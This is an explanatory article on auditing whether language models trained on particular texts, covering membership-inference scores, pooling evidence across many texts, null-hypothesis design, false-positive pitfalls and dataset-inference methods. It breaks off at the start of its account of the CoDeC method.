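# Combining weak per-example signals to audit model training sets

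## What a training-set audit asks, and why one example says so little

A training-set audit tries to establish whether particular texts were used to train a language model. Developers of the leading models seldom publish their training data, so an outside auditor has to infer this from the model's behavior. Computer scientists have studied the single-text version of this problem since 2017 under the name membership inference, which means classifying a text as a member or non-member of the training data. With large language models, one text rarely gives enough evidence to classify it, so auditors now pool the evidence from hundreds or thousands of texts in a single test.

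Two cases serve as running examples. The first is a public benchmark of about 1,000 questions, which developers use to compare models. If the questions and answers leaked into training, a high score may reflect recall more than ability. The second is a corpus of hazardous documents, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens, which a developer says it filtered out before training. A regulator may want to check that claim independently. In both cases, the auditor has a suspect set, the texts whose use is in question, and wants one answer about the whole set rather than an answer for each text.

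### From token probabilities to membership scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61 nats. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss on the training texts, so members of the training set should have lower loss than comparable non-members.

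A membership score turns this expectation into one number per text, by convention higher for likelier members. Four simple scores underlie most of the others, and Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, give formulas for all of them:

- Loss: the average loss over the whole text, with its sign reversed.
- Lowest-probability tokens, known as Min-K%: the same average, taken only over the k percent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Unseen texts should contain more very improbable tokens.
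- Ratio to a reference model: the text's loss under a second model that did not train on it, minus its loss under the audited model. The subtraction removes difficulty that both models share.
- Ratio to compressed length: the loss divided by the size of the text after compression with the program zlib, again with the sign reversed. Repetitive text has low loss in any model, and the division allows for that.

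### Five statistical terms

The numbers in this passage are illustrative. The null hypothesis is the statement we try to reject in an audit. For the benchmark, the null hypothesis is that the model never trained on the 1,000 questions.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose that the benchmark's makers wrote their questions in similar pairs, tossed a coin to choose which question in each pair to publish, and kept the other secret. Under the null hypothesis that no published question reached the training data, the published question should have the higher membership score in about 500 of 1,000 pairs. If an auditor counts 540, the p-value is about 0.006, which is the probability of getting 540 or more heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

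An auditor who flags a model whenever p falls below 0.05 accepts a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 200 models that never trained on the suspect benchmark, the test will flag about 10. Papers on single texts also use "false positive rate" for the share of non-member texts that a score wrongly marks as members. Power is the probability of flagging a model that did train on the suspect benchmark. If the test flags 40 of 50 such models, its power is 80%.

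The AUC of a score is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If three members score 5, 3 and 2, and two non-members score 4 and 1, the member scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67.

### Why the trace of one text is faint

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, directly measured the trace that a single document leaves in a model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's data and training recipe. They re-ran the 50-billion-token stage that follows its main pretraining, after assembling 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty and flipping a coin to decide which document in each pair to add to the data. The institute's own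 run, whose data was otherwise identical, served as the baseline without the insertions. Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single insertion raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, making each token about 2% more probable. The effect varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats per token.

Ordinary differences between texts can easily hide an effect of that size. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from well-known novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym. The loss rose by about 0.4 nats per token, about eighteen times the effect of training on a document once. The sentences were only 10 to 16 words long, which exaggerates the contrast. The rise was the same within noise whether the original had appeared in the training data once or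 a hundred times, so it reflected the novelist's choice of words rather than memorization.

A single example's signal is faint partly because the corpus is so large. OLMo 2 1B had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before the stage that Banaei and colleagues re-ran, and a 4,000-token paper is a billionth of that. Developers also make few passes over each text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on the same total number of tokens in two ways. Their attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Later training also overwrites earlier traces. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first sixth of their run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

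Some texts are also easy for any model to predict. Nik Khah found that loss alone separated ordinary mid-book sentences from altered ones with an AUC of 0.60, whether the corpus held one copy or nearly a thousand. For twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83. But famous lines are common in every large corpus, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.83 comes from this model's exposure to them and how much from their fame.

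Repetition does help an auditor who has a better measure than loss. Banaei and colleagues tested exact copies of whole arXiv papers using a near-perfect reference model. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the share of members they detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because they had only about a hundred pairs at each level of repetition.

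### What present scores achieve

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that most scores barely beat guessing on pretrained models. Earlier reports of AUCs near 0.8 had mostly relied on non-members written later than the members, so the scores were detecting the date. Later work has produced stronger scores, but they require more from the auditor.

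Without a reference model, scores are still poor at detecting whether a model trained on an ordinary pretraining text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares texts from just before and just after a saved checkpoint. Because developers shuffle their data before training, these texts differ only in whether the checkpoint had trained on them. None of the six published scores it tested did significantly better than chance. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, some with each text and some without, to learn what loss to expect in each case. This clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual single pass, and no outside auditor could afford it at the scale of a commercial model.

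*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The ratio of loss to compressed length, one of the oldest methods, did as well as any. The case is different for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small specialised dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared losses over short windows of text instead of whole documents. *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) refined the comparison with a reference model.

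| Training stage | Source | Models | Score | AUC for one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Six scores, including loss and Min-K% | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| Pretraining | Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2 design, 10M to 1B | 128 reference models | 0.547 to 0.699 |
| Late pretraining | Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | Loss alone | 0.519 |
| Late pretraining | Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | Reference: checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 |
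| Late pretraining | Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | Reference: same recipe, other data order | 0.745 |
| Late pretraining | Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | Reference: identical run without the documents | 0.767 |
| All stages, averaged | Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | Ratio to compressed length | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning, one dataset | Chen and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | Loss alone; window score | 0.582; 0.828 |
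| Fine-tuning, news | Tao and Shokri | GPT-2 | Refined reference score, one pass; four passes | 0.843; 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning, synthetic personal data | Tao and Shokri | GPT-2 | Refined reference score, one pass; four passes | 0.644; 0.822 |

Fine-tuning datasets are small, developers often train on them several times, and the model from before fine-tuning is an excellent reference for comparison. A benchmark that leaked into fine-tuning data is therefore much easier to detect than one that appeared once among trillions of pretraining tokens.

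AUC also overstates how well a score can tell whether a single text was in the training set. Banaei and colleagues used the identical run as reference, which no real auditor has, and caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If members made up 0.2% of the candidate texts, more than 99% of the flagged texts would be non-members.

The average of 0.68 in *OLMo-Detect* combines very different results for different types of data, which matters for both running cases. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that was in OLMo 2's training data, the ratio to compressed length reached 0.89 for the 7B model and 0.99 for the 32B model. On academic papers, the better scores averaged 0.50. Shi and colleagues attributed the difference to the type of data rather than to repetition, because web text that the model had trained on nine times was harder to detect than mathematics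 problems it had trained on once or twice. So for some benchmarks even a single question provides real evidence, but results for a hazardous corpus made up of technical papers would probably be closer to 0.50.

### What the auditor can reach

An auditor who receives only text can ask the model to complete a benchmark question or fill in a masked part of it, then compare the answer with the original. *LeakScale* (2026) describes this kind of probe. An exact completion of a long, obscure passage is strong evidence, but it is rare. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were, and estimated that even the easiest member would take over 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. Two prompting methods that Shi and colleagues tested both averaged an AUC of 0.49. In either running case, an auditor with text-only access can do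 little more than search for verbatim recall.

With access to token probabilities, often called grey-box access, an auditor can compute all four scores and run the pooled tests. The service must return probabilities for the auditor's own text, not just for the model's replies. The reference ratio also requires a suitable second model. The public usually gets a model after post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant, and this may make detection harder. *LeakScale* cites work in which it did, but 89% of the average effect remained when Banaei and colleagues put their model through the official post-training recipe. Neither result necessarily holds for other models.

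An auditor who has the weights can compute everything locally and also train the model further. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for reconstructing the second half of each candidate text, expecting it to reconstruct members of the training set more readily. On a difficult set of Wikipedia articles, this method reached an AUC of 0.606 with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2, compared with 0.506 for the best loss-based score.

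An auditor with access to the training corpus can search it directly. Nik Khah used a public index that returns the exact number of verbatim copies of any sentence in about thirty milliseconds. The count is a minimum, because the search misses copies with different punctuation, paraphrases and translations. Even so, a search would settle most of the dispute over a filtered corpus. For a commercial model, only the developer and those it gives access can run one.

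### Why pooling helps, and what it cannot repair

When an auditor averages the scores of many texts, random differences between the texts largely cancel. If the texts are independent, the spread of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, while a shift that all of them share stays the same size. In the data of Banaei and colleagues, the average effect of training is about 0.7 standard deviations for one pair of documents. Averaging 100 pairs would reduce the standard deviation from 0.0309 to about 0.0031, making the same effect about seven times as large as the noise. They measured an AUC of 0.767 for single documents, 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty.

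In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with a weaker starting signal. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and arXiv papers, AUC was 0.501 for a sentence, 0.528 for a paragraph, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers. But pooling only helps if the individual examples carry some signal. On GitHub code, where single paragraphs carried none, AUC was 0.497 for collections of 500 documents.

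Averaging over many examples also preserves any shift they share for reasons other than membership. After the insertions made by Banaei and colleagues, arXiv papers that were never in the training data gained 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. A paper's own inclusion added only 0.0232 nats per token. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of legitimate virology could show low loss on hazardous protocols that the developer had removed. If the auditor's comparison texts came from another field, testing more protocols would only make the false accusation look more certain.

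## Stating the claim and the null hypothesis before scoring anything

The claim that a developer trained its model on a benchmark can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own null hypothesis. An auditor who tests one claim and reports another can reach a false conclusion even with correct calculations. The table gives six versions of the claim for the benchmark of 1,000 questions. A sibling split is another part of the same benchmark, such as a set of practice questions.

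| Claim | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| The training data contained at least one of the questions | It contained none of them |
| It contained at least half of the questions | It contained fewer than half |
| It contained the test split but not the sibling split | It lacked the test split, or it contained the sibling split too |
| It contained exact copies of the questions | It contained no exact copies, though it may have contained paraphrases or quotations |
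| It contained the questions in some form | It contained no copies, paraphrases or quotations |
| The model knows the subject | The model does no better on the subject than a comparable model that never trained on it |

A comparison of average scores can miss a small leak. If ten of the 1,000 questions reached the training data, the average barely moves, so an auditor might wrongly report that nothing leaked. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* that the evidence on single documents is usually too weak to test each question separately and flag the model if any p-value is low enough. Separate tests also require many reference texts. For example, keeping the false positive rate at 5% over 1,000 questions with the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.00005 or lower on at least one question. An auditor who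 ranks each question against n known non-members cannot get a p-value below 1/(n + 1), and so needs at least 19,999 of them.

A small p-value does not measure how much of the benchmark the developer used. In the coin-toss example of the previous section, 540 wins in 1,000 pairs gave a p-value of 0.006. Suppose that a leaked question beats its secret partner 85.4% of the time, as members did in the experiment of Banaei and colleagues. Then a leak of about 11% of the questions would produce 540 wins on average. If a weaker score let a leaked question win only 54% of the time, all the questions would have to leak to produce the same result. Estimating the leaked share directly is harder. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Models* (2025) describes an existing method that requires training reference models, which is impractical for large models with secret training data.

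A model can score well on one half of a benchmark because it was trained on the other half. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a later open model from the Allen Institute, on half of a benchmark at a time. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, it rose by 11.5 points on the half in the training data and 6.5 points on the other half. Membership scores can also mistake examples that resemble training data for training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied image classifiers and found that non-members closely resembling a detected member were often falsely flagged as members too. The false positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand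 times the rate on the full dataset. They concluded that the tests could identify the kind of data a model had memorized, but not reliably the exact items.

A model can complete a text verbatim even when its training set contains no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and retrained. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these sequences had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%.

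A developer's honest report that it removed a benchmark can mislead in the opposite direction. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for texts that pose the same task as a benchmark item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP, and no single published filtering method they tried removed more than 6.5% of such duplicates. File format also matters. Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as LaTeX source and estimated that the effect on PDF versions of the same papers was 35% as large, with a confidence interval from 10% to 53%. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that someone who tampers with the training data can make membership tests unreliable even when close variants count as members.

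A membership test can mistake a model's familiarity with a subject for training on particular texts. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Neither set was in their model's training data, but the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

The developer claims that it did not train on the hazardous corpus. If that claim is the null hypothesis, failing to reject it does not confirm it, since the test may have had too little power. *CDI Copyrighted Data Identification in Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns image generators, confuses the two conclusions in a single sentence, where it calls a non-significant result inconclusive but also treats the model's training set as independent of the suspect data. A regulator who wants positive evidence of absence has to reverse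 the null hypothesis to something like "the training data contained at least 5% of the corpus" and try to reject that.

### Why one model gives no sample from the null

Even with a clear null hypothesis, an outside auditor may be unable to find out how often the test would produce a false positive. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* for cases where a data owner tries to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained on their data.

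Zhang and colleagues begin by making the null hypothesis precise. "The model was not trained on x" could describe endlessly many models, including ones trained on near copies of x, so it does not define a probability. They therefore imagine that the developer has collected a dataset D that includes x, which can be a single text or a whole collection. The developer then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to remove x and train on the remainder, D₀, or keep x and train on the full dataset, D₁. The null hypothesis is that the model f was trained on D₀.

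The auditor computes a test statistic T(f, x), such as the model's loss on x, and flags the model if the result falls in a rejection region S. The false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a random result of training on D₀.

In this formula, x is fixed and the model is random, because two training runs on the same data produce different models, for instance when they process the data in a different order. The false positive rate is the share of runs without x that would lead to a false accusation. To estimate it directly, an auditor would train many models on D₀ and count the false accusations. But an outside auditor has only one model, which may have been trained on either D₀ or D₁, and usually knows neither the rest of the corpus nor the training procedure. The auditor therefore has no sample from the null hypothesis.

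The usual substitute is to keep the one model and check how often known non-members score in the rejection region. Zhang and colleagues show how badly this can fail with an example they call the "bad" model. Suppose that when a developer trains without x, the loss on x is 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the other half, while the loss on every other unseen text is always 1. An auditor who flags a model when its loss on x is below 0.5 has a true false positive rate of 1/2. But if the auditor has just one of the wrongly flagged models and checks it on 1,000 other unseen texts, the loss is 1 every time, so the estimated false positive rate is 0. Checking more texts would not help, because the loss on x varies between models and the auditor has only one.

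An auditor can avoid this problem by ranking a randomly chosen text against the alternatives that were not chosen, but only if publishing the chosen text did not change the rest of the training data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, J.K. Rowling draws her hero's name at random from a list, so the first Harry Potter book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. A developer later removes every excerpt of the books from its corpus, which makes the null hypothesis true. An auditor then compares the model's loss on the published text with its loss on versions that use the other names. If the list had 100 names, the published version should have a 1% chance of ranking first. In practice it would almost certainly rank first, because the training data still includes Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry Potter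 with Leo Osborne across the whole web, including in everything the books inspired, and then training a new model. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues are unconvinced by authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books, since a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia.

The same objection applies to benchmarks. People can discuss published questions in papers and forums but not secret ones, so a model trained only on those discussions could still score the published questions higher. An auditor can address this by using the null hypothesis that the developer trained on neither the questions nor any text that exists because the benchmark was published. Rejecting it supports a weaker claim, that the developer trained on the questions or on something derived from them. This would be enough to cast doubt on a benchmark score, but not to show that the developer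 trained on the questions themselves.

### Which premises hold, and for whom

All of the premises hold when an outsider audits a closed commercial model with texts that nobody randomized before publication. How much the "bad" model matters in practice depends on whether the claim is about one text or many.

The worry is realistic for single texts. Hayes and colleagues found that for many training-set members, their attack had close to a 50% chance of being correct, so the result could change with the random seed or the model under test. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the same attack flagged inconsistent sets of examples across runs at very strict thresholds, although its scores still ranked examples usefully.

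For collections, variation between runs seems to matter less. Banaei and colleagues compared two official OLMo 2 runs that used the same data in a different order. On documents they had not inserted, the two models' average log-probability differed by only 0.0001 nats per token, less than 1% of the effect of training on a document once. The rest of the training data mattered far more, as the gains on unseen arXiv papers in the previous section showed. This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that someone auditing a collection should worry more about what else was in the corpus than about the random seed.

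A developer, or a regulator with the developer's cooperation, knows the corpus and can remove x from it. They can search the corpus for exact copies of x, and retrain without x to test its effect on the model. Retraining also handles the Harry Potter example, because the reviews and Wikipedia articles stay in D₀ and the retrained models will learn the name too. But a regulator who ranks the audited model against models trained on D₀ needs 19 of them for a threshold of 5% and 99 for a threshold of 1%, which is too expensive for a frontier model.

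A single retrained model can still make the scores more sensitive. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 matched pairs for 80% power to detect training on a collection when their reference model used the same recipe and a different data order, compared with 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before that stage of training. Their test's validity came from matched non-members and a coin toss within each pair, not from the retrained model.

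*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) describes these differences in terms of causal inference. In any one training run, a text is either included or left out, so researchers can't observe both outcomes for it and can only estimate average effects over many texts. Retraining with random inclusion is like a randomized trial, while testing a finished model is like an observational study. The observational approach requires that inclusion was as good as random among texts with the same observed features. It also requires that every text had some chance of being included and some chance of being left out. A famous benchmark may well fail the second condition, since almost any large web crawl would pick it up. The paper's method is designed to measure how well an attack works using texts already known to be members, which an outside auditor may not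 have.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), who favor dataset inference and include one of its inventors, concede part of the criticism in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*. They collected posts by a single blogger, split them at random, and fine-tuned a model on one part. The standard test wrongly indicated that the model had also trained on another part, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The null hypothesis was that, on average, the suspect set scored no more like training data than the held-out set did. That hypothesis can be false even if the model never saw the suspect set. Here, each post had its own content, and taking several passages from each one widened the differences between the sets. Zhao and colleagues propose generating synthetic comparison texts and correcting for the remaining differences. This may fix a poor reference set, but a model that had learned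 about Harry Potter only from Wikipedia could still look like one trained on the books.

Niu and colleagues offer a stronger reply. They treat the model as fixed and the documents as random. Their key condition is exchangeability, meaning that swapping unused suspect documents with known non-members would not change the joint distribution of the scores. If this holds, the p-values are valid for this particular model, however oddly it behaves, without any retraining. In the "bad" model example, suppose the auditor had drawn x at random from 1,000 candidates and used the other 999 as non-members. The chance of drawing the one text on which the model misbehaves would be 1 in 1,000.

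Zhang and colleagues accept this reasoning when someone has made a random draw. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary data ever come close enough to exchangeability without one. Niu and colleagues calculate how much a departure from exchangeability can raise the false positive rate. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the real distribution of scores and an exchangeable one assign to any event. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% then has a true rate of at most 5% plus δ. But δ applies to all the scores jointly, so a slight difference shared by many documents can make it large. Suppose two sets of 1,000 unseen texts have independent scores that differ by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. A one-sided comparison of the averages at the 5% level would flag the model about 30% of the time.

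The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad for cases with a random draw or retrained models, but their objection holds for the ordinary outside audit. The auditor can show that a model's behavior on the suspect set is unusual compared with its behavior on a particular reference set, but cannot use this to establish a false positive rate for the claim that the developer trained on the suspect set.

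### What to fix in advance

The guarantees of Niu and colleagues also assume that the auditor settles the whole scoring procedure without looking at the documents that will determine the p-values. They use one collection of documents to fit the score, another to put the scores of individual passages on a common scale and a third to calibrate the final result. An auditor should write down the claim, the null hypothesis and the following choices before scoring anything, and ideally leave a dated copy with someone outside the audit:

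- Suspect set: the exact version of the benchmark, whether to score the answers along with the questions, and which items to exclude, such as questions copied from older public sources.
- Score: the formula, any reference model, and how to handle long texts.
- Pooling rule: how to combine the scores into one result, and whether the test looks for a higher average or for any difference at all.
- Threshold: the p-value at which to flag the model, and enough reference texts to reach it. When an auditor ranks a document against 99 non-members, the p-value moves in steps of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.025 works as 0.02.
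- Stopping rule: how many texts to score and when to end the audit. An auditor who keeps adding texts until p falls below 0.05 will wrongly flag more than 5% of models, unless the test allows for repeated looks.

Flexibility in any of these choices can produce a false accusation. Suppose an auditor tries six independent scores on a model that never saw the benchmark and reports only the best. The chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 26%. Real membership scores are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but the auditor would not know by how much.

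Banaei and colleagues chose their main score in advance and disclosed that their tests on collections were exploratory. They also tried a refined score that divides each document's result by an estimate of its noise. This reduced the matched pairs needed for 80% power from 13 to 7. An auditor could reasonably adopt the refined score for the next audit, but switching to it after seeing the current audit's results would invalidate the p-value.

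## Comparing the suspect set with texts the model never saw

An auditor who has one finished model, and no random draw from before its training, needs a reference set of texts that the model cannot have trained on but that otherwise resemble the suspect set. Any other difference between the sets can look like training. Of three methods from 2024 and 2025, LLM dataset inference uses real unseen texts, post-hoc dataset inference generates artificial ones, and CoDeC compares the suspect texts with one another. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran all three on models whose training data is largely known and counted 201 correct answers out of 335.

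### Dataset inference with real unseen texts

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, pooled weak membership signals to help a company prove that a rival had copied its image classifier or its data. They analyzed a simple linear classifier trained on m examples, each with D dimensions of random noise that the classifier partly memorizes. Someone who judges one example at a time is right with probability Φ(√(D/2m)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls toward one half as the training set grows. Someone who pools all m examples is right with probability Φ(√(D/8)), regardless of m, because the signal in each example shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, but averaging over m examples shrinks the noise by the same factor. The result is too optimistic for most audits of language models because it assumes the auditor can pool the whole training set,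 and a benchmark of 1,000 questions is only a tiny part of that set.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the idea to language models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split: divide the suspect set and the reference set at random into halves A and B.
2. Score: compute 52 membership scores for each text. These include the loss, Min-K%, the ratio to compressed length, comparisons with small reference models, and the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms. Many of them overlap.
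3. Fit: on the A halves, label each suspect text 0 and each reference text 1, and fit a linear regression that predicts the label from the scores. This gives each score a weight.
4. Test: on the B halves, combine the scores of each text using those weights, and run a one-sided t-test of whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the reference texts.

The t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. If each side has n texts and the averages differ by d standard deviations, then t = d√(n/2). For example, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations gives t = 0.71 and a p-value of 0.24 with 100 texts on each side, but t = 2.24 and a p-value of 0.013 with 1,000.

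The auditor needs separate halves because a regression on 52 scores can always separate the texts used to fit it. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this leaves only 500 for the test. Maini and colleagues used the regression to set the weights because no single score worked everywhere. Synonym substitution, for example, did well on philosophy papers but worse than chance on medical abstracts.

The method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, that the reference texts are strictly private, and that the auditor can see the model's loss. Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's rejected drafts as the reference set for the published chapters. Drafts are usually private, but authors reject them for a reason, and other people quote and discuss only the published version, so the two sets may well differ. Maini and colleagues expect a court or another arbiter to obtain access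 to the loss from the developer. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) presents a variant that needs only the model's output text. With 1,000 texts per dataset, the variant wrongly flagged one unseen dataset on each of two small GPT-Neo models.

Maini and colleagues tested their method on the Pythia models and the Pile, the public corpus that Pythia trained on. The Pile suits this test because it comes with validation texts that Pythia did not train on, drawn from the same sources as the training texts. For each of 20 subsets of the Pile, they compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 validation texts. With the 12-billion-parameter model, every p-value was below their threshold of 0.1, and many were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. More than half of the subsets needed only about 100 texts to get below the threshold.

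They also compared two groups of 500 validation texts from each subset, and no p-value fell below 0.1. If the p-values had been exact and independent, 20 such comparisons would have produced two false positives on average, with only a 12% chance of none. The lack of false positives may be due to the conservative way they merged p-values from ten repeated splits.

### How a difference between the sets becomes a false detection

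Maini and colleagues showed that a membership score can appear to work only because the two sets differ in date. WikiMIA, a popular collection for testing these scores, uses older Wikipedia articles as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. Min-K% had reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it. Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation split, so that Pythia had trained on neither set. Min-K% still separated the older texts from the newer ones with an AUC of 0.7. When they compared Wikipedia training and validation texts from the Pile, which do not differ in date, the AUC was close to 0.5.

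Pooling makes this error much worse. For example, if scores in both sets are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a difference in means of 0.74 standard deviations. With 100 texts in each set, t is about 5.2 and the p-value is below one in a million. An auditor would report near-certain evidence that the model was trained on texts it never saw.

Zhao and colleagues identified another problem, which comes from the fitted weights. If the unseen reference texts happen to be simpler than the suspect texts, they will have lower loss, which should count as evidence against training on the suspect set. But the regression is fitted only to separate the two sets, so it can give the loss a negative weight, and the difference then counts as evidence of training. Although the final t-test is one-sided, the procedure as a whole can therefore flag a difference in either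 direction. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by forcing all the weights to be positive, but that does not help when the difference between the sets is in the same direction as the effect of training.

Differences of this kind are common in collections that researchers assemble after a model's release. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, guessed membership without querying any model. On eight published collections, their guesses beat the best reported membership scores. On WikiMIA, a classifier based only on which words each text contained found 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best score. *SoK* (2024) reports that a similar classifier beat chance on every released collection of this type, and that the most predictive words were mainly years.

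Choosing texts from nearly the same date reduces the problem but may not remove it. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline.

A shift can also hide training. Shi and colleagues built a second version of their benchmark without matching members to non-members. The AUC of every score they tested changed significantly on three to six of the seven types of data, by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered the AUC of the ratio of loss to compressed length by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't assume that a poor reference set will always bias the result in the same direction, and can't correct for it by choosing a stricter threshold.

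### Generating the reference set

Zhao and colleagues designed post-hoc dataset inference for auditors who have no suitable unseen texts. They first asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts, but a small classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases.

Their final method generates only the ends of short passages. The auditor cuts the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and fine-tunes a language model on some of them. The auditor then splits each remaining passage in two, and the fine-tuned model writes a new ending from the original beginning. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings become the reference set. On a set of blog posts, the same classifier could barely distinguish the real endings from the generated ones,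 with an AUC of 0.52.

Even so, ordinary dataset inference on these endings produced p-values below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the posts. Zhao and colleagues therefore train two classifiers to recognize generated endings. The text classifier sees only the words, and the combined classifier also sees the audited model's membership scores. Each gives a probability that an ending is generated. For each pair of endings, the auditor calculates

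D = [c_comb(generated) − c_comb(real)] − [c_text(generated) − c_text(real)],

where c_comb and c_text are the two classifiers' probabilities. A one-sided t-test then asks whether the average of D is above zero. For example, suppose that the text classifier gives the generated ending 0.55 and the real one 0.48, while the combined classifier gives them 0.60 and 0.45. The gaps are 0.07 and 0.15, so D is 0.08. If D is positive on average, the model's scores reveal something that the text classifier missed, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training.

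That attribution is only safe if the text classifier detects every difference in wording that could affect the scores. The classifier is a small two-layer network. A model with billions of parameters may respond to oddities in generated text that the classifier misses, even if the model never trained on the real endings.

In the original experiments, which used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and 16 subsets of the Pile, the method detected all 16 training sets at a threshold of 0.05 and flagged none of the 16 unseen sets. According to the paper's text, every p-value for unseen data was above 0.1, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. An auditor using the 2024 work's threshold of 0.1 would have flagged those four.

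### Testing whether examples still help

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs no reference set at all. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, built it on the fact that language models can pick up patterns from examples in a prompt. The auditor measures the average log-probability of a text's tokens twice, once with the text alone and once with another text from the same dataset in front of it. The difference is

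Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it.

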